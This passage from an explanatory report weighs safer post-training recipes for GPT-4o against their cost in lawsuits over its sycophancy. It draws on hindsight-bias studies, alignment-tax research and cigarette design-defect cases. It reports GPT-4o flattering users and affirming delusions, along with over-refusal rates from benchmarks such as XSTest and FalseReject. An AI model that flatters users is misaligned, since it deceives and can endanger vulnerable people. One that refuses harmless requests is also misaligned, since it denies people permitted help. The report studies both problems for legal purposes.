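An experiment by the research group Epoch AI helps to separate inventing a method from knowing about it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave two AI models 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a better way of doing post-training. It compared their results with those of a method that people had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI model had seen the paper describing that method. After an adjustment for slower training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6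 Sol achieved 15% of the published method's gain. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement, with a share of 2% according to Epoch AI's full report.

Two newer models, whose training data probably described the method, did better. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the original result. The newer models may also have been better at research in general, which limits the comparison. An AI model's failure also doesn't prove that human engineers would have failed.

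Still, the experiment gives a family reason to be cautious about proposing a technique that nobody had published by the relevant date, even where the law allows it. It also supports an argument OpenAI might make about the 2023 papers, that a team can know a method and still struggle to make it work.

### Reducing the effect of hindsight

A court can give more weight to warnings written before the release, because their writers couldn't have known about the injury. For example, OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the April 2025 update. But lawyers already know about the injury when they choose which warnings to show the jury. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's remark that after a disaster "a signal is always crystal clear". If staff raised 40 concerns about an update and only one came true, the jury should also hear about the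 other 39.

The drawbridge experiment suggests that old warnings are not enough by themselves. Both groups of students saw a memorandum from before the flood that listed several dangers and recommended that the city consider a winter operator. Three-quarters of the students who didn't know about the flood still decided against hiring one, while most of those who knew about it thought the city should have hired one.

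Using experts who don't know about the injury would probably help more. The students at the planning meeting were in that position, and far fewer of them wanted the precaution. But almost every AI researcher has heard of GPT-4o's flattery, so a court would have to hide the purpose of the exercise. A neutral organiser could give ten engineers a description of an unnamed chatbot, a budget and a selection of research published before May 2024, and ask them to plan its post-training and tests. If seven planned to test for sycophancy, that would be better evidence than one paid expert's opinion of what everyone knew. The engineers might still draw on later research without realising it.

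An older AI model can avoid that problem if its training data ends before the relevant date. An expert could ask such a model for ways to make a chatbot flatter users less. Its answers would help show whether an idea was already known, but not whether the idea worked or whether OpenAI's engineers should have chosen it.

An expert can also fix the list of alternatives before testing any of them. This mainly prevents the expert from trying techniques until one succeeds by luck. Suppose 20 techniques all do nothing, and each has a 5% chance of looking effective in a test. The chance that at least one looks effective is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With a fixed list, the jury can see that one success came from 20 attempts. A list chosen by hand after the injury could still favour techniques that look relevant now, so the expert should build it with a rule, such as including every remedy for sycophancy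 from before May 2024 that a predefined search finds.

There is little evidence that fixing a list reduces hindsight bias itself. Rubin discusses a survey by Blank and colleagues of 351 researchers presenting their work at conferences. Researchers who had recorded their plans before seeing the results were no more or less likely than others to say they had expected those results (a correlation of −0.01). Blank and colleagues concluded that psychologists had overestimated how general the bias is. The survey relied on self-reports, so it doesn't rule out a benefit in court.

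Telling jurors to ignore what happened later may have little effect. In Kamin and Rachlinski's trial version, the judge warned some of the students that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of other ways events could have turned out. Of those students, 56% found the city liable, compared with 57.7% of those who heard no warning. In earlier studies, people who had to state reasons for other possible outcomes showed less bias. A judge could therefore use a verdict form that asks jurors to write down why a careful developer might have chosen a different technique, or none, although Kamin and Rachlinski did not test such a form.

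The most drastic remedy is to split the trial so that jurors decide what the developer should have done before they learn what happened. Kamin and Rachlinski cite studies in which jurors found fewer defendants liable when courts divided trials into stages. That doesn't prove those verdicts were more accurate, and the courts hadn't divided the trials to hide the outcome. Jurors would also guess from the existence of a lawsuit that somebody had been hurt.

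Withholding some facts from jurors might still help in the coordinated California cases. The judge could ask one jury which techniques were feasible at the date of each GPT-4o update, without telling it about any family's loss, and leave the individual conversations for later trials. Withholding the losses would be harder for the rest of California's risk-benefit test, because jurors have to consider how severe the harm was.

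## What the safer recipe would have cost

If a jury accepts that OpenAI could have trained a safer GPT-4o with the techniques of the time, OpenAI can still argue that the safer model would have been a worse product. Capability cost is the usefulness, accuracy, speed or money lost by using a safer recipe. Each side has to specify which loss it means, because solving fewer mathematics problems is very different from seeming cold to users.

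### The parts of the cost

| Part of the cost | How an expert can measure it |
|---|---|
| Lost accuracy or skill | Give both models the same tests of mathematics, programming, reading and knowledge |
| Over-refusal | Send both models harmless requests and count how many they decline or deflect |
| Slower or dearer answers | Compare the length of the replies and the computing time they take |
| Extra training | Add up chip-hours, staff time and the price of new data |
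| Delay | Estimate what users lost by keeping the previous version for longer |
| Users' dislike | Compare ratings, choices between replies and how many people come back |

A company pays some of these costs once and others with every reply. If a new round of post-training costs $500,000 and the model then handles 100 million conversations, the training adds half a cent to the cost of each. Suppose the recipe instead teaches the model to consider whether a request is dangerous before answering, which adds 100 words to a typical 400-word reply. The company then generates 25% more text for as long as it runs the model, and users wait longer.

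Delaying an update often does less harm than it seems, because users keep the previous version in the meantime and lose only the improvement. If OpenAI had held back the April 2025 update for a month, people would have kept using the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI soon restored anyway.

Over-refusal is harder to measure because the result depends on which harmless requests the expert sends. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of requests in XSTest, an older set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. They refused between 15.2% and 45.2% in FalseReject, a newer and harder set. OpenAI could use FalseReject to suggest that a safer recipe would make a model refuse far too many harmless requests, while a family could use XSTest to suggest that it would refuse almost none. The expert needs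 a sample of real conversations to estimate the rate for ordinary users.

Some refusals also have nothing to do with training. The same study recorded 1,584 refusals for Anthropic's Opus 5, but a filter stopped 794 of those requests before they reached the model. A different training recipe could have changed only the other 790.

The expert should include requests that a model ought to refuse, because a model that answered everything would have no over-refusal. *RefusalBench* (2026) adds 15 such requests to its 141 prompts about biological research and sends each of those 15 to 19 models, five times per model.

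### Why an average can hide a loss

Researchers usually measure lost general ability as a model's average score on several tests before safety training minus its average afterward, as *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) does. A large gain on one test can therefore cancel out losses on the others.

*Addition by Subtraction* (2026) shows how an average score can hide a loss. After safety training, the open model Llama-3-8B lost 3.67 points on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, but gained 14.26 on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Its average over five tests rose by 3.1 points, but the gain on TruthfulQA does little to make up for the loss for someone who uses the model to learn science. The average for a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, rose by 2.0 points, but would have fallen by 0.9 without TruthfulQA.

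An average over users can hide losses too. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) measures the losses separately for each language by comparing four large models with copies whose refusal mechanism had been removed. This comparison isolates the losses caused by refusals, but it would miss any other damage from a training recipe. An expert should report results separately for each ability and each large group of users, and OpenAI should have to name the ability it thinks GPT-4o would have lost.

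### What different methods have cost

According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers first studied this loss in 2021, under the name "alignment tax". OpenAI saw it in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Reinforcement learning from people's preferences made the model better at following instructions but worse on some tests of translation and reading comprehension. OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing text from the first stage of training into the later stage. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a much larger model without preference training, so it had become more useful to them despite the lower test scores.

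*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as one that safety training "inevitably" imposes. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together, without assuming a loss of usefulness. The second view fits the results better, because the losses range from almost nothing to about half of a model's score.

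In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained copies of s1.1-32B, an open model that reasons at length before it answers. They trained one on 1,000 harmful questions, each followed by a short, fixed line of thought and a refusal, and another on 1,000 examples from SafeChain, a dataset with much longer reasoning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead changed the data used in the first stage of training. They removed text related to biological weapons, about 8% of the documents, and trained new base models on the rest.

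*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to reward reasoning models for recognising dangerous requests, keeping harmful content out of both their reasoning and their answers, making the two agree, and offering useful advice when refusing. It also kept training the models on mathematics and programming.

| Change | Model | Effect on safety | Effect on ability |
|---|---|---|---|
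| Short refusals (Huang and colleagues) | s1.1-32B | Harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8% | Average of three reasoning tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5% |
| SafeChain (Huang and colleagues) | s1.1-32B | Harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 30.8% | Same average fell from 63.4% to 56.3% |
| Filtered first-stage text (O'Brien and colleagues) | New models with 6.9 billion parameters | Models resisted 10,000 steps of training meant to restore the dangerous knowledge | No loss observed on unrelated subjects |
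| Several safety rewards (Sun and colleagues) | Open model with 7 billion parameters | Average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8 | Average of five tests fell from 65.5 to 64.8 |

The short refusals left s1.1-32B worse at reasoning than the ordinary model it came from, which had averaged 40.8%. The extra training took only about 10 minutes on eight chips with the short refusals and 15 with SafeChain. Safety training can also make a model less capable without making it safer. When Huang and colleagues used SafeChain on another model, LIMO32B, its score on graduate-level science questions fell by 8 points and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

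Their measure of harm is also debatable. One of the questions they treat as harmful asks what "the f word" is in Spanish. OpenAI could fairly call a refusal to answer that question over-refusal, so part of the apparent gain in safety may be a loss of usefulness.

The SAVeR² result shows little apparent loss of capability, and Sun and colleagues say their method effectively eliminates that loss. But the 7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. These percentages fit a test of 166 problems, which would mean the model solved 56 instead of 66. A drop of that size could be due to chance, and a model twice as large improved slightly on the same test.

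Over-refusal is the bigger problem. The original model refused 4.7% of harmless requests in three test sets, and the SAVeR² version refused 47.7%. When the researchers added harmless requests to the training, the refusal rate fell to 22.3%, with a small loss of safety. The safety scores in their main results match those of the version that refused 47.7%. The high reasoning average and the 22.3% refusal rate therefore seem to come from different models, and an expert who quoted both as results of one recipe would mislead the jury.

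### Why some changes are cheap

Sun and colleagues explain this mathematically. Let *s* be the direction of change in the model's parameters that most improves safety, and *r* the direction that most improves reasoning. A small step of size *η* in direction *s* changes reasoning by about *η*(*s* · *r*), where *s* · *r* means multiplying the matching parts of the two directions and adding the results. If *s* · *r* is negative, the step makes reasoning worse.

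Suppose there are only two parameters, with *r* equal to (1, 0) and *s* equal to (−3, 4). Multiplying their matching entries and adding the results gives −3, so the two goals conflict. The researchers' method removes the conflicting part of *s*, leaving (0, 4), which still gives 64% of the original improvement in safety and, to a first approximation, does not harm reasoning. If *s* were (3, 4), the goals would not conflict and the method would remove nothing. In the 7-billion-parameter model, leaving out this correction lowered the mathematics score by 2.5 points and the programming score by 1.2, so the correction explains only a small part of the method's success.

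The content of the training data probably matters more. Short refusals taught s1.1-32B to stop thinking early, which hurts performance on every difficult task. Huang and colleagues suggest that examples resembling a model's own earlier writing do less damage. SafeChain came from a DeepSeek model, and a related DeepSeek model trained on it lost only 1 point on the science questions. However, that model's rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

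O'Brien and colleagues had the advantage of removing a subject that few users need. Their filtering took about a day and a half on 80 chips, which was under 1% of the computing used for training. At $3 per chip-hour, it would cost less than $9,000. The cost is this low only if the developer filters before training.

Filtering would probably do less to prevent flattery, which is a way of responding rather than a body of knowledge. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the conversation. A user with a delusion likewise supplies the material himself, so a model can agree that his neighbours are plotting against him without having read about them in training.

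Leaving the thumbs-up signal out of GPT-4o's training would probably have damaged its other abilities less than adding thousands of refusals at the end, because OpenAI would not have had to train the model out of a habit it had already learned.

### When users like the harmful quality

OpenAI's most awkward argument is that many people liked GPT-4o the way it was, which tests of mathematics and programming don't measure. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people talk with GPT-4o for eight rounds about a real conflict in their lives. A system prompt instructed the model to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

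People who talked to the flattering version rated the quality of its replies 9% higher and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. They were also 25% more convinced they had been in the right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The final paper, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), covers three experiments with 2,405 people and reports a 9% to 15% increase in rated quality.

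These figures probably overstate how much popularity a model would lose without sycophancy, though OpenAI could cite them. The system prompt for the less popular version told GPT-4o to treat people's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the experiment compared a sycophantic model with a harshly critical one. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. A kind but honest model might lose much less popularity.

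One of the experiments also varied the tone of written replies. Approval of the user's actions significantly affected how people rated the quality of the replies, but a warm, informal style did not. This suggests that OpenAI could have made GPT-4o less approving and kept it friendly without losing much more goodwill. However, each participant read only one reply, and people who have talked to a chatbot for months may care more about its tone.

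GPT-4o's real users reacted more strongly. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI brought the model back for paying subscribers. The protests are good evidence that some people valued GPT-4o intensely, but they don't show how many did, or whether those people missed its flattery, warmth, writing style or just its familiarity.

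### Two answers from the cigarette cases

American courts have already ruled on whether a safer product must satisfy people who like the dangerous one. Norma Rose smoked for more than 40 years and developed lung cancer. She and her husband argued that two tobacco companies should have made cigarettes with less tar and nicotine, and a jury agreed. In *Adamo v Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp* (2008), New York's highest court ruled for the companies because the plaintiffs had not shown that smokers found light cigarettes as satisfying as regular ones.

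The court said plaintiffs do not need such proof in every case, but needed it here because a cigarette's only function is to give pleasure, unlike a saw, which has to cut wood. Judge Pigott dissented and would have ordered a new trial in which the companies had to prove that smokers would reject the safer design.

*Adamo* may not help OpenAI much, because ChatGPT also writes code and explains homework. A safer model that did those things equally well would keep most of ChatGPT's usefulness, even if some people enjoyed it less. OpenAI could reply that ChatGPT's function is to please the user when someone comes to it for company.

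Massachusetts took a different approach in *Evans v. Lorillard Tobacco Co.* (2013). Marie Evans started smoking Newports at 13, helped by free cigarettes handed out near her home, and died of lung cancer at 54. Her son's experts proposed a cigarette with too little nicotine to cause addiction. Lorillard replied that ordinary smokers wouldn't accept it. Evans herself had once tried a brand that was supposed to be less harmful and hadn't liked it.

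The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court agreed that addicted smokers would reject the safer cigarette, but it asked whether the design would be reasonable to a "rational, informed consumer" whose freedom to choose was not substantially impaired by addiction. If addicted smokers' preferences were the test, it reasoned, the more addictive a chemical was, the more the law would protect it. The court also held that the family did not have to prove Evans would have switched to the safer cigarette, and it upheld $35 million in compensation.

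Both points would help a family suing OpenAI. If the same reasoning applied, OpenAI couldn't defeat the claim by arguing that the user would have left a less flattering ChatGPT for another chatbot. But the court doubted that its approach to preferences would matter for other products, because no other legal product is as addictive. It also accepted that a safer design can change a product too much, and said that a car is not a reasonable alternative to a motorcycle. OpenAI could make the same objection to a chatbot that refused all personal conversation.

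In April 2026 the same court upheld another verdict based partly on safer cigarettes, in *Armand Fontaine vs. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2026). Philip Morris had told the jury that none of the proposed alternatives was scientifically or commercially viable. The company's appeal mainly concerned punitive damages, so the ruling adds little to the question of whose preferences should count.

### Whether a preference caused by the defect should count

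The argument for counting users' enjoyment is that adults may reasonably choose pleasant company, even company that flatters them, and most people who enjoyed GPT-4o came to no obvious harm. The court in *Evans* was persuaded by the opposing argument that if a chatbot makes people dependent, their reluctance to give it up is partly a product of the defect. On this view, a developer shouldn't have a better defence because its model created more dependence.

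A court that followed *Evans* could ask people who had never relied on GPT-4o to choose between the two versions. This might not help the families, because participants in Cheng and colleagues' study preferred the flattering version after a single conversation, too soon for dependence to explain the preference. Such a comparison is harder for plaintiffs to win with chatbots than with cigarettes, since people who aren't addicted to nicotine have less reason to object to its removal.

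The requirement that the consumer be informed may therefore matter more. Participants described the flattering model as objective or fair about as often as others described the critical one that way. If they preferred it because they thought it was giving them an honest opinion, they were mistaken. An expert could test this by telling people that one version tends to approve of whatever users say, then asking which version they would want for advice about a serious problem.

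It seems fair to give full weight to a preference for warmth, and much less to a preference for false reassurance that people mistake for honest advice. To separate the two, an expert has to compare GPT-4o with a model that is equally friendly but more honest. If the alternative is also colder, nobody can tell whether users miss the warmth or the false reassurance.

### Weighing harmful replies against needless refusals

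Suppose the alternative recipe lowers the rate of harmful replies by 4.8 percentage points, as in the earlier invented experiment, and raises the rate of needless refusals by 0.5 points. If the model handles 1 million conversations with people at risk and 100 million ordinary ones, and we count one reply from each, the recipe avoids 48,000 harmful replies and adds 500,000 needless refusals.

An expert could easily miss the increase from 1% to 1.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual level of confidence, the expert needs about 7,700 harmless conversations for each model, and several training runs to rule out chance.

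Let *w* be the number of needless refusals that a jury considers as bad as one harmful reply. The recipe is worth adopting if 48,000 × *w* is greater than 500,000, so *w* must exceed about 10.4. The experiment's 95% interval for the improvement, 2.9 to 6.7 points, puts this threshold between about 7.5 and 17. The expert can calculate the threshold, but choosing *w* is a moral judgment for the jury. If the jury can't decide, the side with the burden of proof loses on this issue.

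A family might say that *w* should be in the thousands, because a harmful reply can contribute to a death and a refusal usually wastes a minute. If one harmful reply in 10,000 leads to a serious injury, the recipe prevents about five such injuries and adds roughly 100,000 refusals for each one. OpenAI could answer that some refusals are serious too. If one refusal in 10,000 turns away someone who urgently needs an answer, such as a parent whose child has swallowed some pills, the recipe turns away 50 such people. Both sides should therefore read the harmful replies and the refusals before they assign a weight to either.

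OpenAI could also have used the safer model only when a conversation looked dangerous, much like the switching system it began testing in September 2025. Suppose a classifier, a program that sorts conversations, has the same error rates as the filter in the earlier example, so it recognises 90% of the at-risk ones and wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary ones. The safer model then handles 900,000 at-risk conversations and 1 million ordinary ones:

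| Where OpenAI uses the safer model | Harmful replies avoided | Needless refusals added | *w* at which the two balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every conversation | 48,000 | 500,000 | 10.4 |
| Flagged conversations, if over-refusal rises by half a point in them | 43,200 | 5,000 | 0.12 |
| Flagged conversations, if it rises by 20 points in the ordinary ones | 43,200 | 200,000 | 4.6 |

In the second row, the safer model would be worth using even if a harmful reply were no worse than a needless refusal. But the third row may be more realistic, because a classifier tends to flag harmless conversations that sound dangerous, and a cautious model is most likely to refuse those. If all 500,000 extra refusals came from wrongly flagged conversations, using the safer model only on flagged conversations would add as many refusals as using it everywhere and would prevent fewer harmful replies.

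This arrangement would require OpenAI to run two models, and users might notice an abrupt change of manner in the middle of a painful conversation. It also wouldn't help in the 10% of at-risk conversations that the classifier misses. A family that proposes it has to show that both the classifier and the training recipe were practical at the time, and that the classifier would have flagged their relative's conversations early enough to help.
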